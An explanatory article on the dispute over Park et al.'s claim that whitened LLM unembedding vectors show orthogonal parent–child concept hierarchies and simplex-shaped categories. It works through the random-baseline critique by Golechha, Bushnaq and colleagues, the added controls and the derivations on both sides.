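# "Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models": the random-baseline critique of Park et al.

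## What Park et al. claimed and how they measured it

Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of a few thousand numbers. Some interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these models, look for meaning in how the vectors lie relative to one another. In June 2024, four researchers at the University of Chicago reported in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) that the difference between the vectors for a narrow concept (mammal) and a broad one (animal) is at a right angle to the broad concept's vector. They also reported that the vectors for members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a solid. Six months later, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears for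 made-up concepts, and even for random vectors that don't come from training. If they are right, finding this geometry in a trained model is little evidence of what the model has learned. Most of the disagreement is about the method of measurement.

### How a model scores the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After it has processed a text x, its last layer leaves a vector λ(x), the final state. The model also holds a vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector of that token. To score y as the next token, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, λ(x)·γ(y). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

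P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). Adding a vector v to the final state, which researchers call steering, changes this log-ratio by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text. The arrangement of the unembedding vectors is studied because it determines how any change to the final state affects the output.

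Park et al. measure the angle between two vectors by its cosine, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. In the standard example, the step from "king" to "queen" runs nearly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", so the shared direction can represent the change from male to female. In this dispute, a concept vector is the vector that researchers estimate for an attribute, such as "is a mammal", from the unembedding vectors of words for things with that attribute.

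### Why whiten the vectors

Three of the four Chicago researchers had already described a problem with measuring angles between raw unembedding vectors. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) observed that one can apply any invertible linear map to all the unembedding vectors, and a compensating map to the final states, without changing any probabilities. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, training cannot favour one of these versions over another. But the angles between unembedding vectors differ from version to version, so a cosine between raw vectors depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

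To resolve this, Park et al. required causally separable concepts to be at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. For example, language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently. A causal inner product is any rule for computing dot products that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. The requirement is meant to help with steering, since a push from English towards French should not also make the next word more likely to be feminine. By the log-ratio formula, the push leaves gender unchanged exactly when its dot product with the step from "king" to "queen" is zero.

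Finding such a rule directly would take the vectors of a very large number of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch took a shortcut through an assumption about vocabulary: if you draw a word at random, the value of one concept tells you nothing about the value of a causally separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for example, barely helps you guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption the covariance of the unembedding vectors, meaning how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary, determines the causal inner product up to one free scaling factor per dimension. They had no principle for choosing these factors and set them all to one. What results is whitening:

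g(y) = Cov(γ)^(-1/2)(γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix. The formula subtracts the average, then shrinks the directions in which tokens differ a lot and stretches those in which they differ little, until the variance is equal in every direction and no two directions correlate. The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product between whitened vectors g(y). If the theory holds, whitening also makes it possible to use the same vector to measure a concept and to steer it, whereas the raw coordinates require two vectors.

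This formula uses only the vocabulary's mean and covariance, not a list of concepts, so anyone can whiten random vectors in the same way. The critics later relied on this in their critique.

### From a list of words to a concept vector

The 2023 paper represented concepts only as directions, which have no length. Park and colleagues gave them lengths by the following argument. Suppose steering along a direction for "is a mammal" makes mammal words more likely without affecting anything else. Then it must not change the relative odds of "dog" and "cat", since both are mammals. So all mammal words must have the same projection onto the direction (how far a vector extends along it). All non-mammal words must likewise share one projection, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The shared projection of the mammal words is then a natural length for the mammal vector.

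Real words do not line up so exactly, and the vector has to come from an estimate. For a concept w, take the whitened vectors g_w of its words. Their average, E[g_w], already gives a usable direction, but a noisy one, because the words on the list also differ from one another in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical technique for telling groups apart, corrects for this by giving less weight to directions in which the words scatter widely:

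direction: g̃_w = Cov(g_w)† E[g_w], rescaled to length 1

concept vector: ℓ_w = (g̃_w·E[g_w]) g̃_w

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of the inverse because the matrix may not have one. The second line sets the length of the concept vector to the average projection of the concept's words. A word list has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so the usual formula would give an unreliable covariance, and Park and colleagues used an estimator designed for such cases.

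To test the result, Park et al. fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words, then projected the remaining 30% and a set of random words onto it. On the scale they used, the theory predicts 1 for words with the attribute and 0 for all others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and the random words close to 0.

### Right angles between parent and child

The central claim is Theorem 8 of the paper, on what Park and colleagues call hierarchical orthogonality. With animal as the parent concept and mammal and bird as its children, its first three parts read:

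(a) ℓ_animal is at a right angle to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal.

(b) ℓ_animal is at a right angle to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.

(c) ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant is at a right angle to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.

A fourth part extends the pattern to chains of three, such as organism, animal and mammal.

Under (a), a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a step perpendicular to the parent's vector. The step from animal to mammal is therefore perpendicular to the animal vector, but the mammal vector itself is not. For example, if the animal vector had length 3 and the step had length 4, the mammal vector would have length 5 by Pythagoras, and its cosine with the animal vector would be 3/5, or 0.6.

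The reasoning behind (a) starts from what each vector does when added to the final state. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal has zero dot product with words that are not animals, since both vectors project them to zero. Among animals, it separates mammals from the rest. It therefore represents a contrast that exists only within the animal category, between "an animal, but not a mammal" and "a mammal". Adding the animal vector has to make animals more likely as a group without changing the proportions among them. If that vector had any component along ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, adding it would shift those proportions and contradict its definition, so the two must be orthogonal.

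Part (b) follows by subtraction. If ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal are both perpendicular to ℓ_animal, then so is their difference, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. For (c), adding the plant vector must not affect the choice between birds and mammals either, so ℓ_plant is also perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, and therefore so is ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant.

The theorem assumes that the concept vectors exist, and only experiments can show whether a given model has them. The proof uses "hierarchy" only to mean that one word list contains another, as when every mammal word is also an animal word, so the words on a list need not have anything in common.

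### Categories as polytopes

For a category with several members, Park and colleagues define the polytope representation as the convex hull of the members' concept vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. Three concept vectors that do not lie on a line form a triangle, and four that do not lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are simplices, which are polytopes whose vertices are affinely independent.

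The definition is very permissive. As Park et al. point out, it gives a polytope to {dog, sandwich, running} as readily as to {mammal, bird, fish}. To say something about natural categories, they add the proposition that if a model can produce any probability distribution over k mutually exclusive attributes, the k vectors form a simplex. For three attributes, the argument is that a model needs a direction that raises the probability of "fish" without changing the odds between "bird" and "mammal", and no such direction exists if the three vectors lie on one line. When plotted, the words of each category should then cluster at that category's corner, and in the plots for Gemma they roughly do, with some scatter.

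This and the right angles together give the picture that made the paper attractive. The contrast between plants and animals occupies one set of directions, the choice among mammal, bird and fish occupies a perpendicular set, and so on down the tree.

### Models, data and the reach of the method

The main experiments use Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions. The concepts come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words by meaning and links the groups by "is a kind of". Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They merged any concept that had a single child with that child, and used only one parent for concepts that had several. They repeated the noun analysis on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. WordNet's subdivisions of "animal" include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", so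 for the pictures of animals and plants the researchers instead had ChatGPT-4 list mammals, birds, fish and so on, and then inspected the lists by hand.

Across the WordNet nouns, the cosine between a parent's vector and the step to its child was close to zero, as (a) predicts. When Park and colleagues centred the Gemma vectors but did not whiten them, it was not close to zero. They treat this as support for the causal inner product, and it may be. But the right angles appeared only in the whitened coordinates in this test, so the interpretation depends heavily on what whitening does by itself.

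The method covers only the final layer, because whitening relies on the unembedding vectors, which multiply only the final state. Park and colleagues state this limit and leave open how to interpret angles in the inner layers, where much interpretability work takes place. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn that citing this line of theory to support claims about intermediate layers goes beyond what it proves. Golechha and colleagues add that the framework needs concepts that show up in single output tokens, and that it is unclear how to define "sycophancy" or "truthfulness" that way.

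### The order of events

Park and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 3 June 2024 and revised it while the argument over it was going on. On 27 July the paper won the $1,000 first prize at the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in Vienna, a one-day meeting with 93 accepted papers.

Satvik Golechha and Nandi Schoots then published a short critical post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They ran the prize-winning code on lists of emotions and lists of random words and got similar plots. Lucius Bushnaq commented that he and Euan Ong had also been sceptical, that they suspected the whitening step, and that Ong was already running tests on made-up hierarchies. Bushnaq proposed comparing notes.

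On 9 October 2024, Park and colleagues posted a second version of their paper that added controls, including randomly chosen parents and shuffled unembedding vectors. Four days later, Kiho Park replied under the short post, agreeing that "our original experiments lacked sufficient baselines" and arguing that the new controls answered the objection.

The longer critique, by Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Schoots, followed in December. It keeps the emotions and the random words, and adds mathematical arguments and a test on an untrained unembedding matrix. Its abstract calls the right angles and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

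Both works appeared at ICLR 2025 in Singapore. Park and colleagues gave an oral presentation, a format reserved for the top 1.8% of submissions. The critique appeared in the blogpost track, and Golechha and colleagues said on their poster that they "undermine" Park et al.'s conclusions with results from random data.

The longer critique discusses none of the October controls: the random parents, the shuffling, or the test in which Park and colleagues estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The critics almost certainly knew about these controls. They cite the right-angle result as Theorem 8, its number in the revised paper, but it was still Theorem 6 in Park and colleagues' workshop talk in July. One of the critics also mentions, in the comments under the short post, having received "much better random shuffling controls" from Park's group by email. So although the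 longer critique came out two months after the revision, it mostly answers the experiments in the first version.

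## Why made-up categories also give right angles and polytopes

Golechha, Bushnaq and their co-authors took the meaning out of Park et al.'s experiment in two ways. They tested absurd categories with the trained vectors, and the sensible categories with untrained vectors.

### Nonsense words and an untrained matrix

To make the absurd categories, the critics asked ChatGPT for five lists of about 100 unrelated words each. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the list "random 1" begins with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine, and "random 4" with ocean, microscope, tiger, pasta and umbrella. Each list replaced a category such as mammal or bird, and the five together replaced animal. With the original code and settings, the plots looked much like those for animals, including the simplex.

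The other experiment, added in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. The critics again got plots with right angles and polytopes, and concluded that this geometry does not "emerge" during training.

All of this evidence is visual. On their ICLR poster, the critics write that random concepts follow "the exact same geometry", but they give no cosines or averages to support this. The plots show similar shapes, but can't establish whether the angles for the nonsense categories are as close to 90 degrees as those for the animal categories.

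The nonsense lists are also less random than their names suggest, because nearly every word printed from them is a common noun for something visible. One reader had a similar worry about ChatGPT's choices and drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The simplices appeared again, but the random sets lay closer to the centre than the animals did, and the two-dimensional plots looked less crisp than the critics' plots. So simplices still form with a proper random draw, but they may be smaller.

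A commenter under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* questioned the two-dimensional plots in both the original paper and the critique. Every mammal word is also on the animal list, so the mammal words help determine the animal axis and are bound to fall on its positive side. The same is true of "random 1" and the combined nonsense list. The commenter therefore asked why anyone would expect the figure to look different. After checking the original code, the commenter added that the vertical axis appears to be the part of the mammal vector perpendicular to the animal vector. If so, the two axes meet at a right angle whatever the data, and relation (a) would show up only in whether the tip of the mammal vector is directly above the tip of the animal vector.

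A rough calculation, which neither paper contains, shows how strong this effect is. It assumes that the whitened vectors are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of 2,048 dimensions, and that a concept vector is the plain average of its words. Each word then has a squared length of about 2,048. In a list of 100 words, each word contributes a hundredth of the average, which gives it a dot product of about 20 with that average. The squared length of the average is also about 20. On a scale where 1 means "has the attribute" and 0 means "does not", the listed words therefore score 1 on average and all other words score 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in both groups. A hundred random words thus score about four and a half standard deviations higher than the rest of the vocabulary, only because they were included in the average. For a combined list of 500 words,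 the standard deviation rises to about 0.49, which may be why the reader's two-dimensional plots looked less crisp.

### Six tokens worked by hand

To explain the right angles, Golechha and colleagues first imagine a model with six tokens, a to f, and as many dimensions as tokens. They suppose that whitening makes the six token vectors perpendicular, and we can take each vector to have length 1. We can then invent categories unrelated to how the model uses the tokens. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

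In the version on LessWrong, the critics define the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c and the lant vector as a, and state that relations (a), (b) and (c) of Theorem 8 all hold. Relations (b) and (c) do hold, but (a) does not:

ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2

The sum points in the right direction but is three times too long. Under Park et al.'s rule, the length of a concept vector is the average projection of the concept's words onto its direction. Here each of the three tokens has a projection of 1/√3, and a vector of that length in the direction of a + b + c is the mean, (a + b + c)/3. With the mean, the relation holds:

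ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

Relations (b) and (c) hold either way, because they depend on the bleggs and rubes only through dot products with lant minus nant, which are zero whatever the vectors' lengths. With this repair, the made-up hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly, which is what the critics want to show.

The six vectors in the example can't all be perpendicular after whitening, because whitening begins by subtracting the average vector, and six vectors that sum to zero span at most five dimensions. They become the corners of a regular simplex, and the cosine between any two of them is −1/5. The relations still hold. If the vectors again have length 1, the dot product of the blegg mean with lant is (1 − 1/5 − 1/5)/3 = 1/5, and so is the dot product of the blegg mean with itself. Every blegg token has this same dot product with the blegg mean. The average of any subcategory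 of bleggs therefore has it too, so the step from the blegg mean to the subcategory mean is perpendicular to the blegg mean.

### More tokens than dimensions

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. For this case, "Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models" uses the standard fact that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random directions in n dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the unit vector in the second direction. The squares of that vector's n coordinates sum to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 2,048 the standard deviation is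 about 0.022, and roughly two thirds of random pairs are within 1.3 degrees of a right angle.

Golechha and colleagues therefore conclude that made-up hierarchies satisfy Theorem 8 up to errors of order 1/√n. A measured dot product would have to be clearly smaller than that to improve on the baseline.

There is a gap in this argument, because trained vectors aren't random. The critics say only that whitening "might often" make most of them nearly orthogonal. In fact it has to, on average, as a short calculation from the definition of whitening shows. Stack the k whitened vectors as the rows of a matrix G. Whitening means that GᵀG equals k times the identity matrix. It follows that the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of tokens, each token's pair with itself included, sum to k²n, and that the squared lengths sum to kn. If each pair counts in proportion to the product of its squared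 lengths, the average squared cosine is

k²n / (kn)² = 1/n

After whitening, a typical pair of token vectors is exactly as close to perpendicular as a pair of random vectors, whether or not the model has been trained.

But the result constrains only the average over some 65 billion pairs of tokens. Two hundred mammal words make up only 40,000 of those pairs, fewer than one in a million, so their vectors could point in very similar directions without noticeably changing the average. The critics' claim on their poster that whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal" is right for tokens picked at random, but it doesn't imply that whitening erases the similarity between "dog" and "cat".

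The definition of a causal inner product requires right angles between causally separable concepts. As the critics point out, it doesn't rule them out between other concepts, so a coordinate system with too many right angles would still satisfy the definition.

### The right angle comes from nested lists

Relation (a) requires both nearly perpendicular tokens and a parent list that includes the child's words. If the parent's and child's vectors were unrelated, their dot product would be close to zero, so the dot product of ℓ_child − ℓ_parent with ℓ_parent would be about minus the squared length of ℓ_parent, which is far from zero.

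Park and colleagues agree and give a derivation in Appendix G of the revised paper. Their example of a child category is {dog, sandwich, running}, and its parent adds France, scientist and diamond. They treat the words' whitened vectors as random draws from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length close to d. For simplicity, they use the mean of the word vectors as the concept vector, since the discriminant-analysis estimate is similar.

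Write A for the sum of the three child vectors and B for the sum of the other three. Then:

ℓ_child = A/3

ℓ_parent = (A + B)/6

ℓ_child − ℓ_parent = (A − B)/6

The dot product of the last two is (A·A − B·B)/36. Both A·A and B·B are close to 3d, so the result is close to zero. The same happens in general, with N_a words in the child and N_b others in the parent, because the extra weight on the child's words in the difference exactly offsets the negative weight on the rest.

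Under the same assumptions, the parent's mean and the step from it to the child's mean are statistically independent. The cosine between them therefore varies around zero like the cosine between two random vectors, with a standard deviation of exactly 1/√n, which is about 0.022 for Gemma, whatever the sizes of the lists. Neither paper gives this result. Park and colleagues plot their WordNet cosines on an axis that runs from −1 to 0.25, where 0.022 is hard to tell from zero. Meaningless lists would also give a cosine near zero when every child's list lies inside its parent's.

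Part of the result doesn't even depend on randomness. Suppose that a parent's children are disjoint and together cover its whole list, and that every concept vector is the mean of its words. Let child i have N_i of the parent's N words. The parent's mean is then the size-weighted average of the children's means, so

Σ (N_i/N) (ℓ_i − ℓ_parent)·ℓ_parent = (ℓ_parent − ℓ_parent)·ℓ_parent = 0

This identity, also in neither paper, holds for any vectors, trained or random, whitened or not. If there are only two children, of equal size, and the dot product is +3 for one, it must be −3 for the other. So for mean vectors, you can't learn anything about the model from the average of these dot products over a complete set of children, only from their spread around zero.

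The identity fits the experiment only loosely. It concerns dot products, whereas Park et al. plotted cosines, which are dot products divided by the vectors' lengths. Their vectors come from discriminant analysis and are not plain means. WordNet categories can overlap, and the researchers dropped every concept with fewer than 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, so the remaining children need not cover the parent. These differences must matter, because the identity also holds without whitening, yet the unwhitened cosines in their test were not close to zero.

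The two sides are closer on the main point than the tone of the dispute suggests. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hierarchy is set inclusion, and that set inclusion alone produces the right angle. They reply that they are interested in natural semantic hierarchy, and that the right angle remains in the trained model when they estimate parent and child from separately drawn samples of words.

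### What a simplex can show

The polytope claim is weaker than the right-angle claim, since any set of concepts forms a polytope by definition. The further claim that natural categories form a simplex could fail. But a few points fail to form a simplex only if they line up, as three points on one line do, and random points in 2,048 dimensions have no chance of doing that. It would have to be arranged, for example by taking two lists of equal size and adding their union as a third category. If each category's vector is a plain mean, the third then falls exactly halfway between the other two. Mutually exclusive categories can't include such a union, because it overlaps both lists.

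Park et al.'s proposition also implies only that the vectors of natural categories form simplices. The converse, that vectors which form a simplex belong to a natural category, doesn't follow, and the five nonsense lists are a counterexample to it.

The critics also point out that the convex hull of k points is flat, like a triangle in a room, when k is smaller than the number of dimensions n. It has no n-dimensional volume, so a random vector falls inside it with probability zero. Having more categories than dimensions would barely change this. Golechha and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi to show that it would take on the order of 2^1024/2048 categories, a number with 305 digits, before a new vector was likely to fall inside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2022) reports the same effect in machine learning, where new data points rarely fall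 inside the convex hull of the training data in more than about 100 dimensions, and the amount of data needed to change this grows exponentially with the dimension.

All of this is correct, but it applies to a claim that Park et al. hardly relied on. They did not argue that categories are special because other concepts stay outside their hulls. In his October 2024 reply, Kiho Park wrote that the contribution was giving concept vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. The researchers still listed polytopes among their main results in their April 2025 ICLR talk.

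The testable part is Corollary 10 of Park et al. It concerns the projection of every token onto the plane that contains the differences between the concept vectors for mammal, bird and fish. According to the corollary, all mammal words land on one point, all bird words on a second and all fish words on a third, while words outside the three categories land on zero. Park and colleagues don't expect an exact fit, because training is unlikely to find perfect representations. Park conceded in the reply that the words in the plots are "slightly dispersed".

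Unlike the bare simplex, this prediction is about individual words. But the published plots are a poor test of it, because Park and colleagues estimated the corners from the same words they plotted. By the calculation above, a hundred random words also gather around 1 on the axis of their own average, so the nonsense lists were bound to cluster at their corners. In one plot the animal vector is also perpendicular to the triangle of mammal, bird and fish, but this is relation (b), which nested lists also produce.

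The size of the simplex may be more informative than its shape. In the same simplified model, the average of 100 unrelated words has a length of about 4.5. If the words had an average cosine of just 0.05 with one another, the length would be about 11, because the component they share doesn't cancel out. This would explain why the reader who drew random tokens found them closer to the centre than the animals were. It also gives some support to Park's emphasis on length, although the reader's observation was informal and included no numbers.

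A fairer test of the corners uses held-out words, meaning words that weren't used to estimate them. A held-out word from a random list should not land near that list's corner, so it should score about 0. In Park et al.'s test of single WordNet concepts, the held-out words scored close to 1.

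## Whether the added controls separate meaning from geometry

Kiho Park conceded in the reply to the critics' short post that the first version of the paper lacked baselines. The revised version adds them to the WordNet test of relation (a), the right angle between a parent's vector and the step to its child. For one baseline, Park and colleagues used random concepts as parents. For another, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words and ran the test both on full word lists and on a separate sample of words for each concept. They repeated these tests for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B, with much the same results. Only the test with separate samples distinguishes a trained model from random data.

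### A random parent

In the random-parent control, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a randomly selected concept and recomputed the cosine, which moved far from 0. They infer that high-dimensional space alone doesn't explain the right angles for true parents, since random parents are in the same space and don't produce them.

The inference doesn't hold, for a reason that Lee and colleagues give in a footnote to their survey. Call the child's vector w and the random parent's vector r. The cosine depends on the dot product

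(w − r)·r = w·r − r·r

Since w and r are unrelated, w·r is close to zero, and r·(w − r) is close to minus the squared length of r. According to the survey, the contrast with true parents "largely reduces to the trivial observation" that this length is not zero. If w and r both have length 1, then w − r has length √2 and the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71, which corresponds to the same 135-degree angle that an untrained matrix would give.

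Learned similarity brings the control closer to 0. If w and r have equal lengths and the cosine between them is c, the control gives −√((1 − c)/2), which is −0.71 for c = 0 and −0.63 for c = 0.2. We should therefore expect a large departure from 0 when the model has learned nothing that connects the two concepts.

The same problem affects the test of relation (d), on chains such as organism, animal and mammal. Park and colleagues chose both the parent and the grandparent at random, again got cosines far from 0, and drew the same conclusion. For three unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between successive differences is −0.5 whatever the model has learned.

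The control refutes the crudest version of the objection, that every cosine in a space this large is near 0. But the critics' example with bleggs and lants depends on nested lists, and it doesn't predict a right angle when the parent is unrelated to the child.

### Shuffled words on full lists

Shuffling gives each word the vector of another randomly chosen token. "Dog" might get the vector of a punctuation mark and "cat" that of a piece of a German word. The mammal list is still a subset of the animal list, but its vectors no longer have anything to do with mammals. The vocabulary as a whole still contains the same vectors, so the mean, covariance and whitening don't change.

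With full word lists, the shuffled vectors gave cosines near 0, as the real ones did. Park and colleagues' derivation for nested lists predicts this result. A cosine near 0 on full lists is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

The best quantitative support for the critique is the shuffled baseline in Park et al. It covers the whole WordNet noun hierarchy, with a cosine for every concept, whereas the critics' own experiments showed plots for five nonsense lists.

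### A separate sample for each concept

To avoid set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words, sampled independently for each concept, so a word in the mammal sample may be missing from the animal sample. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the cosines for the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2. They call −0.2 "highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space" and conclude that the right angle does reflect semantic structure.

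They are right that −0.2 is far outside chance, since its magnitude is about nine times the standard deviation for random directions (0.022). But they don't explain why the shuffled vectors give that value. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, explains it under the assumptions of their appendix, which are that the vectors are random, nearly perpendicular and of squared length d, and that a concept vector is the plain mean of its words' vectors.

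Suppose that the child has 100 words and the parent has 200, including those 100. The samples then contain 70 and 140 words. Each of the 70 sampled child words has a 70% chance of being in the parent's sample too, so about 49 words are in both. Write c for the child's mean and p for the parent's. Only a word's product with itself contributes to a dot product, so

c·p = 49d / (70 × 140) = d/200

p·p = 140d / 140² = d/140

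With full lists, c·p and p·p would both equal d/200, so their difference would be zero. With samples, c·p is 30% smaller than p·p, because 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample. The cosine between c − p and p is then −0.24, or −0.16 if the parent has four times as many words as the child.

In general, if the samples contain a share q of each list and the parent has m times as many words as the child, the expected cosine is

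−(1 − q) / √(m + 1 − 2q)

| Share of words sampled | Parent has twice the child's words | Parent has four times the child's words |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| 70% | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| 50% | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| close to 0% | −0.58 | −0.45 |

The reported −0.2 corresponds to a parent with about 2.7 times as many words as the child. The match is rough because WordNet lists vary in size and the actual estimates come from discriminant analysis, but it shows that the baseline value comes from the sampling. If Park and colleagues had used 90% of the words, the shuffled cosines would probably have been closer to −0.1 with the same model and concepts.

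The bottom row of the table covers samples that share almost no words, as happens with a random parent. If the lists are also equally long, the formula gives −0.71 again. In the shuffled test with 70% samples, parent and child lose only some of their shared words, so that test is a partial version of the random-parent control.

### Why the real vectors stay near 0

The real and shuffled vectors went through the same sampling, so their different results must come from how the vectors relate to the words. The simplest explanation is that words in the same category have similar vectors. If all animal words share some component, the animal mean and the mammal mean both contain it, whichever words are sampled. The shared component cancels out when we subtract one mean from the other, and it makes the parent's vector longer. Both effects reduce the influence of the missing words.

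Even a small similarity between animal words moves the expected cosine closer to 0. If any two animal words in the earlier lists of 100 and 200 words have a cosine of 0.05 with each other, the expected result is −0.08 instead of −0.24. For lists of 500 and 1,000 words, it is −0.04, while the shuffled value stays at −0.24 because it depends only on the ratio between the list sizes. If the mammals also share a component that other animals lack, the step from animal to mammal is longer and the cosine moves still closer to 0.

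The split-sample control therefore detects a learned component that the words in a category share. This contradicts the strongest form of the critique, since random vectors don't pass the test. But Theorem 8 is more specific. It requires every child to have exactly as much of the animal component as the parent does, so that the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

Shared components don't guarantee that the step from a parent vector to each child vector is perpendicular to the parent. Suppose animals divide into two equally large groups, and the words of one group score 20% above the average on the animal direction while the words of the other score 20% below it. If the part of each step that is perpendicular to the animal vector is as long as the animal vector, the cosines between the steps and the animal vector are about +0.2 and −0.2. The cosines average to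 zero, but neither step is perpendicular to the animal vector.

The evidence for the specific claim is therefore how tightly the cosines of individual children cluster around 0 when the samples are separate. In this example, a cosine of 0.05 would mean that a child's words score only about 5% above the parent's average, which would support the theorem well. Park and colleagues plot a cosine for every concept, but they describe the values only as close to 0 and give no number for their spread.

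Park et al.'s estimator may also contribute to the result. Discriminant analysis favours directions on which the listed words have similar scores, so the animal direction is one on which mammals, birds and fish score alike, if such a direction exists. Its existence would be a real property of the vectors. But with a few hundred words in 2,048 dimensions, the estimator has a lot of freedom to fit a direction to the sampled words, and most of the child category's sampled words are also in the parent's sample.

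An independent repetition of the test found right angles that are only approximate. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used the same estimator on Gemma, with separate 70% samples. The cosines for true parents were close to 0, while shuffled parents and shuffled vectors both gave values further away. (The result for shuffled parents is open to the same objection as the random-parent control.)

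"Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models" then runs the test on artificial vectors that don't come from a language model. Their dot products depend only on the number of steps between words in WordNet, and come from a curve fitted to Wikipedia text. The curve shows how much more often than chance two words occur near each other, an excess that falls roughly exponentially with distance, by about 70% per step. The artificial vectors reproduce the pattern, with more scatter than Gemma's. The right angles aren't exact here either, even though the construction contains no noise.

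Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchy. The experiment supports the explanation that words close in the hierarchy occur together more often, which makes their vectors similar, and that this similarity is enough to produce approximate right angles. Nava and Wyart's conclusion weakens Park et al.'s explanation, which derives the right angle from what a concept vector must do when used for steering. The experiment doesn't show that the pattern is an artefact of high dimensions, because the artificial vectors have the WordNet tree built into them.

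### The comparison without whitening

The right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues left out the whitening, and they count this in favour of the causal inner product. Their theory had singled out that inner product beforehand and doesn't predict right angles under any other. They can add that both versions of the test used full, nested lists, so nesting alone doesn't produce right angles for real vectors in every coordinate system.

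The same result is also consistent with the critique. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening produces the right angles. If it does, they should disappear when whitening is removed.

The comparison can't settle this because it has no shuffled baseline without whitening. In such a baseline, with plain means of random vectors, the parent's mean and the step to the child's mean would still be independent. The cosines would still centre on 0, but they would scatter more widely if most of the variance lay in a few directions. If 10 of the 2,048 directions held half the variance, the standard deviation would be about 0.16 instead of 0.022. Some of the departure from 0 without whitening could therefore be random scatter. If the real vectors departed clearly more from 0 than shuffled ones, the cause would have to be how the meanings of words are arranged in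 the raw coordinates, and whitening would be correcting for it.

Nava and Wyart took small binary trees from WordNet and compared the main directions in which the words' vectors vary with those expected from distances in the tree. In Gemma, the match was better than for shuffled vectors, with or without whitening. The unwhitened vectors therefore contain information about the hierarchy, even though the right angles of relation (a) don't appear in them.

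*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives some support to Park et al.'s choice of coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks each vector down into a few features, ideally interpretable ones. The researchers trained theirs on unembedding vectors and got no meaningful features without whitening. This suggests that whitening can make meaning easier to extract, which would be unexpected if it only erased the relations between words. However, training could also have failed because a few directions with very high variance dominated it. Finding useful features also doesn't establish that there are right angles between parents and children.

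### How others received the controls

In their April 2025 poster for *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the critics still claimed that random data give similar results, even though Park's group had given them improved shuffling controls. The claim is true for full word lists but not for the separate samples, where the shuffled vectors fell to −0.2 and the real ones didn't. At the same conference, Park and colleagues still included hierarchy as orthogonality among their three main results.

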